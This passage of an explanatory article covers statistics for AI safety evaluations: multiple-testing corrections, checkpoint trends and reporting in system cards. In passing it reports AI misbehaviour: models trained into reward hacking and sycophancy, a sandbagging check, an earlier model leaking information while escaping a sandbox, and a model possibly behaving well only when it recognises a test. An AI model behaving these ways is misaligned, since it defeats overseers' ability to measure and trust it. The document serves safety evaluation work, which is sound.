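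This reply does not fully answer a developer who has to decide about a release within days. Vaccaro accepts that planning takes effort and sometimes commits researchers to an analysis they later regret, but gives no figures for the time involved. In a repeated evaluation, most of that effort should come only once, because the same entry can serve for every checkpoint or release, with a new model version and date each time. Reusing it also keeps the results comparable. If a developer doesn't want to reveal its test prompts, it can publish a hash of the entry, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file, and release the entry later.

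A developer will sometimes need an answer before anyone can write a plan, for example after users report a new kind of failure. The developer should then run the test immediately and label the result exploratory. An unregistered test is much better than none, as long as nobody later presents it as confirming a prediction.

A more serious worry is that evaluators who commit to a plan will ignore a danger it did not anticipate, or delay reporting it. Vaccaro discusses a version of this objection, that strict plans discourage unexpected discoveries. She answers that researchers can still explore and publish what they find if they label it as exploratory, and that a surprising result is more convincing when a registered follow-up confirms it.

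A warning about dangerous behaviour, however, can't wait for the follow-up. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon at turn 3, that one reply proves that the failure is possible, and the evaluator can report it without a p-value or a registered metric. But a claim that such replies are becoming more common from one checkpoint to the next depends on which occasions and which summary the evaluator chose. The evaluator can warn the developer about the reply the same day and then register a test of the trend.

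The evaluator should specify in the plan whether the main test continues after an urgent finding, because stopping it would leave the remaining conversations out of the primary metric. The test can usually continue, since the users are simulated and the model's replies do not reach the public.

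## Testing many behaviours, checkpoints and summaries at once

With one primary metric, the answer to the main question depends on a single test, but safety teams usually track many behaviours and want to know if any of them gets worse. Suppose an evaluator compares two models on the mean, slope and any-turn failure rate for each of twelve behaviours, making 36 tests. If the models are equally safe and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. On average, 1.8 tests would give a false alarm.

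Real tests are usually related, which tends to lower the chance of at least one false alarm but doesn't eliminate it. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair. The six comparisons produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time, versus 26% for six independent tests.

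### Why the mean and the slope count as two tests

The mean and the slope come from the same scores, so they might seem too closely related to count as two tests. In the simplest case, however, they are uncorrelated. Suppose the occasions are equally spaced, the score at each of *T* occasions has variance *s*², and any two scores have correlation *r*. The covariance of one score with the sum of all *T* scores is then *s*²[1 + (*T* − 1)*r*], which is the same for every occasion. The slope is the weighted sum Σ*wₜyₜ*, so

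Cov(mean, slope) = (*s*²[1 + (*T* − 1)*r*]/*T*) × Σ*wₜ* = 0,

because the slope's weights add up to zero.

With normal errors, uncorrelated estimates are also independent, so an evaluator who tests both and reports whichever is significant has a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of a false alarm, almost twice the intended 5%. If failures become more common at later turns, the later scores vary more and the two estimates become correlated. For two models that both behave like series B, with independent turns, the correlation is about 0.5, which only lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 9%.

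### Three corrections

A family is a set of tests for which the evaluator controls false alarms jointly. Suppose a family of five tests, one for each of five behaviours, gives p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.20. Three common corrections compare them with different limits:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
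| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 |
| 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Significant results | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold, 0.05, by the number of tests. With five tests, each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is no more than 5%, however the tests are related.

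Sture Holm's 1979 method starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its limit, here 0.030. It keeps the 5% guarantee even though the limits get looser. For example, if three of the five behaviours haven't really changed, at most two p-values can come before the first of these three. The limit at that point is at most 0.05/3, and the chance that any of the three falls below this is at most 5%. Holm's method finds every change that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

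Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published their procedure for multiple tests in 1995. It starts with the largest p-value and moves down until one is within its limit. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even if a smaller p-value is above its own limit.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false alarm in the family, while Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. At a rate of 5%, an evaluator with 40 significant results should expect up to about two of them to be false. The 5% limit is an average over many families, so a single short list can exceed it. If one of the four results above is false, the share is 25%. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively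 related.

Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. In this example, Holm's method gives 0.005, 0.048, 0.048, 0.060 and 0.20. The second and third are equal because no adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it. In *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, the same rule gave three pairs of models the same adjusted value, 0.065.

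### Which tests belong in the family

If the uninteresting test with p = 0.20 were dropped from the example, all four remaining tests would be significant under Holm's method, including the one with p = 0.030. The evaluator therefore has to define the family of tests before seeing the results. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) discloses that its family of eight comparisons was fixed after the results were available. One of the eight was still not significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.077.

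The family also has to include tests that the evaluator ran but did not report. *evalci* ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but it corrects for all 36 pairs. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether models' preferences are coherent, treats all the tests of one model as a family, and this suits a claim about that model. Someone who tests ten models and picks out the most striking result would need one family containing the tests of all ten.

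A reasonable rule is to group tests into one family if each could trigger the same decision. If a rise in any of twelve behaviours would block a release, the twelve tests form one family. Descriptive results that can't affect the decision can be left out of the family.

### 28 tests of consistency training

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied training methods that make a model's answers more consistent with one another, for example by training it on whichever of its answers it was most confident about. They first trained open models to show one of four faults: reward hacking, emergent misalignment, sycophancy, or reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. They then applied seven consistency methods and measured the fault again. For each method and fault, they counted the training runs in which the fault became less common and compared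 this count with what tosses of a fair coin would give.

Seven methods and four faults make 28 tests, so the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/28 = 0.00179. Thirteen of the p-values are below 0.05, where 1.4 would be expected by chance. Six of them pass both Bonferroni and Holm, and twelve pass Benjamini-Hochberg. The difference matters most for sycophancy:

| Method | Runs in which sycophancy fell | p-value | Significant under |
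|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | 4 of 27 | 0.0003 | All three corrections |
| Activation Consistency | 2 of 20 | 0.0004 | All three corrections |
| Multi-View Consistency | 6 of 27 | 0.0059 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| Self-Refinement | 6 of 27 | 0.0059 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| Self-Rewarding | 7 of 27 | 0.019 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| Bias-Augmented Consistency | 7 of 20 | 0.26 | None |
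| Diverse-Decoding | 11 of 26 | 0.56 | None |

A developer would get a significant warning about two of the seven methods using Bonferroni and five using Benjamini-Hochberg. Across all methods, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs (p < 10⁻¹⁰), which supports the longer list. Africa and Mani did not correct their four pooled tests, one for each fault. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, but the three small p-values here would stay significant under any of the corrections.

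The choice of summary measure also mattered. Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking in 20 of 27 runs, which does not meet the Bonferroni threshold (p = 0.019). But the average reduction was 27.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 28.6 over about 25 runs, and a t-test on the size of the reduction would give p < 0.001. Africa and Mani used the direction of change as their main measure because the size varied so much between runs.

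Correcting for the number of tests does not fix a wrong unit of analysis. The 27 runs come from five smaller models with five seeds each and two larger models with one run each. For a claim about models in general, the sample size is closer to seven than to 27. Even if all seven models changed in the same direction, the p-value would be 2/2⁷ = 0.016, well above the corrected limit.

### 32 slopes in conversations with ChatGPT

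*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied whether people and ChatGPT adopt each other's vocabulary. It measured how much more likely a speaker is to use a type of word just after the other speaker has used it. Blevins calculated the slope of this measure over dialogue turns for each combination of eight languages, two speakers (the user and ChatGPT) and two types of word (nouns and grammatical words such as pronouns). Ten of the 32 slopes had p-values below 0.05, where 1.6 would be expected by chance. Three remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction, and five after Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

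Blevins finds no consistent pattern and attributes most of the fluctuation to noise. Of the ten slopes with p-values below 0.05, four are positive and six are negative, so there is little sign of a general tendency. But noise alone is a poor explanation for so many small p-values. If all 32 tests were independent and no real trend existed, ten or more p-values would fall below 0.05 in only about two studies in a million.

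The tests are not fully independent, because the user's slope and ChatGPT's slope come from the same conversations. In an extreme example of dependence from *EvoSteer* (2026), eight copies of a single coin toss always agree, so a test that treats them as eight tosses gives a p-value of 0.004 every time. The number of independent trends in Blevins's data is therefore uncertain, but the strongest ones, such as the decline for ChatGPT's nouns in Chinese, are unlikely to be due to chance. They could still come from differences between short and long conversations, since the sample mixes conversations of two to ten turns and only the longer ones reach the later turns.

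### Repeated tests during training

Developers may also test every new checkpoint during training, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If the model's safety doesn't change and each of ten checkpoints gets an independent test at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Developers often compare every checkpoint with the same baseline measurement. If that measurement happens to underestimate the baseline failure rate, all ten checkpoints will look worse. When the baseline and the checkpoints have equal sample sizes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 29%, but false alarms tend to occur together, so three in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. Using a much larger baseline sample reduces this problem.

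False alarms also become more likely when an analyst keeps checking the result for one checkpoint as more replies come in. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation with no real effect, in which a growing sample was checked up to 100 times, stopping if p fell below 0.05. This gave a false alarm in 37.6% of cases. The rate is lower than the 99% for 100 independent tests because each check reuses the earlier data. But it keeps growing with more checks, and *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that it approaches 100% if the analyst never stops.

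**Alpha spending** divides a fixed total chance of a false alarm, called alpha, among the planned tests. With ten checkpoints and an alpha of 5%, a developer could spend 0.5% on each, or 0.1% on each of the first five and 0.9% on each of the last five. *EvoSteer* points out that the tests don't have to be independent, provided the developer fixes the levels in advance. If the number of checkpoints is unknown, the developer can spend half of the remaining alpha each time, starting with 2.5%. The tenth test would then have a level of only 0.005%, so it would detect only very large changes.

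When a growing sample is tested repeatedly, more refined corrections account for the data that the tests share. With five equally spaced tests, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 for each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, whereas Bonferroni would require 0.01. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) similarly calibrates one cutoff for a monitoring period of 7 or 14 days. In its simulations, this cutoff usually detected real changes about as well as an uncorrected daily test, with fewer false alarms.

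**Anytime-valid tests** let the developer check the results after every reply and stop at any point. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes them as a series of bets against a hypothesis, for example that a model's failure rate is at most 10%. The wealth starts at 1. In an invented example, each failure multiplies it by 2.8 and each pass multiplies it by 0.8. At a true failure rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks.

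Four failures in the first eight replies would bring the wealth to 2.8⁴ × 0.8⁴ = 25, enough for an alarm. With a true failure rate of 30%, the alarm would take a little over 20 replies on average. In the simulation with 100 looks, tests of this kind gave false alarms in about 2% of cases. But they usually need more data than a test with a fixed sample size.

The developer can continue the betting from one checkpoint to the next, using new prompts each time. An alarm then shows that at least one checkpoint failed more than 10% of the time, but not which one. The method also reacts slowly to a problem that follows a long safe period, because the wealth shrinks towards zero while checkpoints almost never fail and has to grow back before there is an alarm. The developer can instead start a new bet at each checkpoint, but then has to divide alpha among the checkpoints.

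### One test for a whole series

A single trend test can replace many comparisons between checkpoints. Five checkpoints form ten pairs, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Suppose the failure rate rises steadily from 10% to 14%, and each checkpoint answers 500 new prompts. The comparison between the first and last checkpoints would be significant after correction about 20% of the time. A test of the slope would be significant about 59% of the time, because it uses all five checkpoints and needs no correction.

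The slope test works well here because the rise is steady. If the failure rate jumped at the third checkpoint and then returned to its old level, the slope would be zero. An omnibus test, which checks for any difference between checkpoints, could detect the jump. It doesn't use the order of the checkpoints, so it is less sensitive to a steady rise, and a significant result doesn't show which checkpoints differ.

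Omnibus tests also suit models that have no natural order. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, one gave false alarms 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, the omnibus test found clear evidence of some difference (p = 0.0005). Five of the 15 pairwise comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and three of these remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction.

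### The risk of missing a hazard

Correcting for multiple tests makes real problems harder to find. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of detecting a given rise in failures at the 0.05 level. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests, the chance falls to about 35%. Restoring it to 80% would take about twice as much data for every test.

In safety work, missing a hazard can be more serious than a false alarm. The hazard may reach users, whereas a developer can often check a false alarm within days by repeating the test. But a team that gets several false alarms from every checkpoint may stop investigating alarms or delay a release that would have made users safer.

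The risk is greatest when a developer releases any model for which no test finds significant harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated this rule in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They scored a new model on up to 32 parts of a test, called slices, and made it slightly worse than the allowed limit on one of them. The rule released the harmful model in 92.7% of trials with one slice and in 99.7% with 32 slices and a Bonferroni correction, which made the harm even harder to detect.

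The drop in that simulation was 0.022, just over the limit of 0.020, so no test with this amount of data could have detected the excess reliably. But the rule can also fail when the harm is large. In another calculation by Zhang and colleagues, the drop was four times the limit, and the rule still allowed the model's release 56% of the time because the measurement was imprecise.

They recommend requiring evidence of safety instead, by applying the margin rule from the medication example to every slice. With 32 slices, this rule released the harmful model in 2.6% of trials. It needs no correction for the number of slices, because a model has to pass the test on every slice, and a model that is too harmful on one slice has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice's test.

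The disadvantage is that safe models often fail too. If a safe model has an 83% chance of passing the test for each of twelve behaviours, and the results are independent, it passes all twelve only 11% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on real digit-recognition data, every new model failed because the tests were too small. A developer who wants this protection therefore has to run larger tests or keep the old model more often.

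A correction is still necessary when the developer tries many candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 checkpoints that were all slightly too harmful and tested them on the same data. Without correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing alpha by the number of checkpoints reduced that rate to 3.0%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes the same problem over time. If a developer checks every new version at a fixed confidence level, the chance of eventually accepting a bad one keeps growing.

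### Ordered tests, screening and costs

Ordered testing avoids splitting alpha between behaviours. The evaluator ranks the behaviours in advance, perhaps by severity, and tests each one at the full 0.05 level until one is not significant. A false alarm can occur only if the first unchanged behaviour gives a significant result, so the chance of any false alarm stays at 5%. If the five p-values from the earlier example came in the order 0.012, 0.001, 0.20, 0.014 and 0.030, the evaluator would report the first two behaviours and stop at the third. The last two would go unreported but might be real hazards, so ordered testing is risky if the evaluator can't predict where problems will appear.

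Screening makes fewer assumptions. The evaluator tests everything with a lenient limit, then retests only the suspicious behaviours on new data. Suppose 4 of the 36 tests in the opening example concern real increases, each with the 80% chance of detection assumed above. With a limit of 0.20, nearly all of the four would pass the screen, along with about six others. The evaluator could retest these ten with samples twice as large and a Bonferroni limit of 0.05/10. Each real increase would have about an 82% chance of passing both stages. Both stages together would use about 56 samples of the original size, compared with 75 for a single corrected round with almost the same chance of detection.

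The second stage has to use new data because the screen favours behaviours that looked bad by chance. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, show how large this effect can be. They used AI systems to search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as a tendency to write overly long summaries of famous novels. Without confirmation, between 40% and 95% of the patterns that existing search methods reported were false. When they spent half of the same query budget on the search and half on testing the proposed patterns with new queries, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average.

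For checkpoints, new data can also come from new training runs. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes a medical AI project whose researchers had checked their validation results many times during development. They set new criteria and tested them on three new training runs, then on held-out test data.

The limit for the screen should depend on how much damage each kind of error does. If a false alarm takes up one day of extra testing and a missed hazard does as much damage as 50 lost days, further testing is worthwhile when the probability of a real hazard is above 1/51, or about 2%. By the same reasoning, a developer might retest a model for weapons instructions after a p-value of 0.20 but ignore the same p-value for unnecessary refusals, although a p-value is not the probability of a real hazard.

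## Reporting the result so that others can judge it

Readers of an evaluation may weigh errors differently from the people who ran it. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients may reject a failure rate that a software company would accept. Evaluators therefore have to publish enough figures for readers to apply their own limits.

### Two reports on model B

Suppose an evaluator runs model B from the earlier examples through 200 conversations of five turns each, and every conversation that fails once keeps failing until the end. These are the invented results:

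| Turn | Unsafe replies out of 200 | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| 3 | 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 4 | 28 | 14% | 9.9% to 19.5% |
| 5 | 36 | 18% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

Here is a bad results paragraph:

> Model B remained stable in extensive multi-turn testing, with an average safety score of 90%. Its score did not change significantly between successive turns after correction for multiple tests.

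The evaluator could defend both sentences. The mean failure rate is 10%, and if the evaluator compares neighbouring turns as though they came from different conversations, the smallest of the four p-values is about 0.04, above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0125. But the failure rate at turn 5 is nine times the rate at turn 1, and the evaluator needs a paired test to detect the increase because the same 200 conversations appear at every turn. At each step, eight conversations start to fail and none recovers. If failing and recovering were equally likely, all eight changes would go the same way with probability 2 × (½)⁸ = 0.008, so all four steps are significant under the Bonferroni limit.

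A good paragraph is longer:

> On average over five turns, 10.0% of model B's replies were unsafe (95% interval 6.7% to 13.3%). This mean is the primary metric in the plan of 2 March. The failure rate rose by 4.0 percentage points per turn (2.7 to 5.3), from 2% at turn 1 to 18% at turn 5. Of the 200 conversations, 36 (18%) contained at least one unsafe reply. The evaluators tested one checkpoint from one training run on 9 March. Each conversation used a different scenario and ran once. The analysis includes the scores of all 1,000 replies. The evaluators calculated these three summaries and tested no other behaviour. They departed from the plan once, by using a newer version of the judge because the planned version was no longer available.

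The mean and the slope appear side by side, so a reader who cares about long conversations can use the slope instead of the mean. The phrase "rose by 4.0 percentage points per turn" gives the unit and direction in words, because a bare "+4.0" or "−4.0" can be misread when some scales count failures and others count safe replies. The counts show that the result comes from a single training run and 200 conversations, rather than 1,000 independent replies.

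The paragraph should be accompanied by a plot of the five rates with their intervals. Neighbouring intervals overlap, and readers may take this as a sign that nothing changed, so the evaluator should note in the caption that the same conversations appear at every turn. In a plot of checkpoints, the horizontal axis should show training steps, with a mark for any saved checkpoint the evaluator chose not to test.

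The report also has to identify the judge and the score that counts as a failure. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same replies with different judges and cutoffs in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research. The share of misaligned replies ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted. That 9-point gap is larger than model B's rise between turns 1 and 3.

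### Current practice in system cards

Developers publish most of their safety results in the system cards (also called model cards or model reports) that accompany new models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked only at tests of knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

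Google reported a trend but gave readers no way to interpret the level of the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored somewhat higher than earlier Gemini models on every test, so readers could tell that the models were improving but not whether they had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

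The three developers also left out different things when they reported results on some version of the same virology test. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results from the final checkpoint unless it specifies otherwise. It mostly compares them with results from earlier releases. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who saw only one of these comparisons could conclude that Anthropic's models were getting safer or less safe, depending on which one they saw.

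In the card, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 expressed distress slightly less often during the later stages of training than other recent models did. This compares levels between models, so it doesn't show whether distress became more or less common as training went on.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoints from different points in training to learn how dangerous capabilities developed. Pooling results across checkpoints, however, hides any trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained checkpoints and the final model. If such a mixture had equal shares of three checkpoints, with sandbagging rates of 1%, 1% and 10%, the pooled rate would be 4% whether the 10% belonged to the first checkpoint or to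 the one the developer was about to release.

A final value can also leave out harm that has already happened. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, all the severe incidents of one kind, in which the model took unwanted actions, involved earlier versions. In one, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a sandbox, a computer set up to contain it, and the model leaked information in the process. Some of Anthropic's most effective training came later, so the final model's failure rate is the right figure for the release decision. But Anthropic's staff and some outside pilot users had already used the earlier versions. To judge the risk to these people, a reader would need the failure rate of each version they used and how long they used it.

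Outside readers have questioned how firmly Anthropic states some of its conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, objects that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An error that affected every checkpoint equally would not show up in the trend, so a report should also state how well the evaluator models agree with people.

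### What a first and last value leave unknown

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. The two values show a rise of 18.6 percentage points, or roughly a factor of ten, but many different series could start and end there:

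| Possible series | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 2% | 6.7% | 11.3% | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Early jump | 2% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Rise and fall | 2% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 20.6% |

A developer who plans to continue training would draw a different conclusion from each of the three invented middle sections. The first suggests a rate of about 25% at the next checkpoint, the second no further change, and the third a fall. In the second series, the developer would also want to know what happened between the first two checkpoints. A pair of values from one run can't show how much the rate would vary if the developer repeated the training.

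A rise in evaluation awareness makes other trends harder to interpret too. If unsafe replies fell from 10% to 5% during the same run, the model might have become safer, or better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Reporting both rates at every checkpoint would at least show whether they changed together.

A relative change also needs a starting rate. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a roughly 30% increase over Opus 4.6 in comments that show awareness of a test. That could mean a rise from 2% to 2.6% or from 20% to 26%. According to the summary, Anthropic attributes the increase more to additional refusals and their wording than to a large change in the model's reasoning about tests.

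### Scores that go out of date

Companies that buy or deploy models often rely on a published score after the developer has released a new version under the same name. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested whether this is reasonable. They evaluated three successive releases from each of four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests covering truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals. They used 200 items and three prompt formats per test, which made 180 evaluations and about 36,000 scored answers.

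Fan and colleagues' primary metric, the average size of the change from one release to the next regardless of direction, was 8.0 percentage points. If the models had not changed and all results were independent, random variation would have produced an average of about 2.2 points. Fan and colleagues treat the ratio of these two averages, 3.6, as an effect size and not as a significance test, because the releases answered the same questions and both changes in each line share the middle release. Later releases were not reliably better, and 47.5% of the changes were declines.

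The results on one bias test show why an evaluator should report every release. The figures are percentages of correct answers, so higher is better:

| Line | First release | Second | Third | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8 | 56.3 | 63.5 | +22.7 |
| Qwen | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 | +2.3 |
| Mistral | 49.7 | 56.2 | 61.3 | +11.6 |
| Gemma | 31.7 | 30.3 | 65.0 | +33.3 |
| Average | 40.7 | 52.0 | 58.2 | +17.5 |

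Qwen's score changed by 2.3 points from first to last, but it rose by 24 points and then fell by 22. Anyone who kept using the second release's score after upgrading would have greatly overestimated the third release. The average of the four lines rose at each step, although only Yi and Mistral did. The main figure of 8.0 points is also an average, and the average change over all five tests was 3.7 points for Mistral and 11.3 for Qwen.

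Fan and colleagues propose that every published trust score should come with the evaluation date and either the exact checkpoint or its release date. They also want developers to repeat the tests after any material change, such as new weights or a new chat template (the format in which the model receives messages). They do not recommend a fixed interval in months, since the gaps between releases were uneven.

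The proposal seems sound even if the 8.0 points do not apply elsewhere. All the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, four of the five tests were modified versions of the originals, and the researchers did not check how much the results depended on the choice of 200 items. They also saved only the number of correct answers for each evaluation, so nobody can now work out which questions a model got right before and wrong afterwards, or run a test that compares the releases question by question. Fan and colleagues have since changed their software to keep the individual results. Evaluators of dialogues should also keep every score, since they need the scores to calculate the any-turn failure rate.

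### What published guidance asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the most detailed checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts. It covers how to report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should identify the model version, report suitable summary statistics with a measure of uncertainty, and state the number of test runs. For full credit, they must also briefly justify their choice of statistics. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to usually be the most informative, because one dangerous answer can matter even if the average is low.

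None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires results from a series of checkpoints or turns, but two come close. One is that a developer that tested only an earlier version of the model should estimate how far that version's capabilities differ from those of the released one. The other is that the developer should predict near-term performance, which would be hard without some measure of trend. A separate criterion is that the developer should state which results would prove its conclusion wrong and whether it registered them in advance. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports from 2025 met this criterion.

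In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to choosing and running tests and to analysing and reporting the results. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models asked for more attention to reliability. They want evaluators to run each task several times (they use five runs) and to report the variation between runs and the worst outcomes as well as the mean. A model that always fails on the same 30% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time have the same average, but a developer can more easily fix or avoid the first model's failures.

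Repeating a test on an unchanged model measures the model's consistency, while repeating it over checkpoints measures change. The comments from Princeton University describe one of the draft's practices as tracking results over time and suggest tracking reliability too, because the accuracy of new models rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while their reliability improved only slightly. The comments don't propose a way to summarise the resulting series.

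The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, built on NIST's draft in its *Best Practice* (2026), which is meant for outside evaluators. The network asks for tests that allow comparison across models, versions or time points, and for the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders throughout. Both are directly useful for a series. But the network leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most of the failure rates discussed here come from such tests.

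Gupta and colleagues address such behaviour more directly. They recommend doing enough runs to support the claimed effect and reporting effect sizes, confidence intervals and the full distribution of outcomes. As a basic form for claims about behaviour, they suggest stating the rate at which it occurs in a given setting with a given evaluator. For a series, the claim would also have to include the occasions and the summary measure.

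One objection to such standards is that demands for more evidence can delay action, as they did with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues reply that uncertain evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as researchers don't present it as settled.

### Common misreadings

Even accurate statements can mislead readers who don't see the figures behind them:

| Statement | Misreading | Clearer statement |
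|---|---|---|
| Model C is stable across turns. | Model C is safe. | Model C fails 30% of the time at every turn. |
| There was no significant trend. | There was no trend. | The slope is between −2.5 and +2.5 points per turn (90% interval). |
| 10% of model B's replies are unsafe. | 10% of conversations contain an unsafe reply. | 10% of replies are unsafe, and 18% of conversations contain at least one. |
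| The average bias score of four model lines improved with each release. | Every line improved with each release. | Two of the four lines improved with each release. |

An equivalence test can support a claim that a trend is too small to matter, but only for the test items and scoring method the evaluator used. In OpenAI's report on o3, both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the virology test. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to find all the correct answers to each question. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling and could therefore no longer detect an improvement in a dangerous capability.
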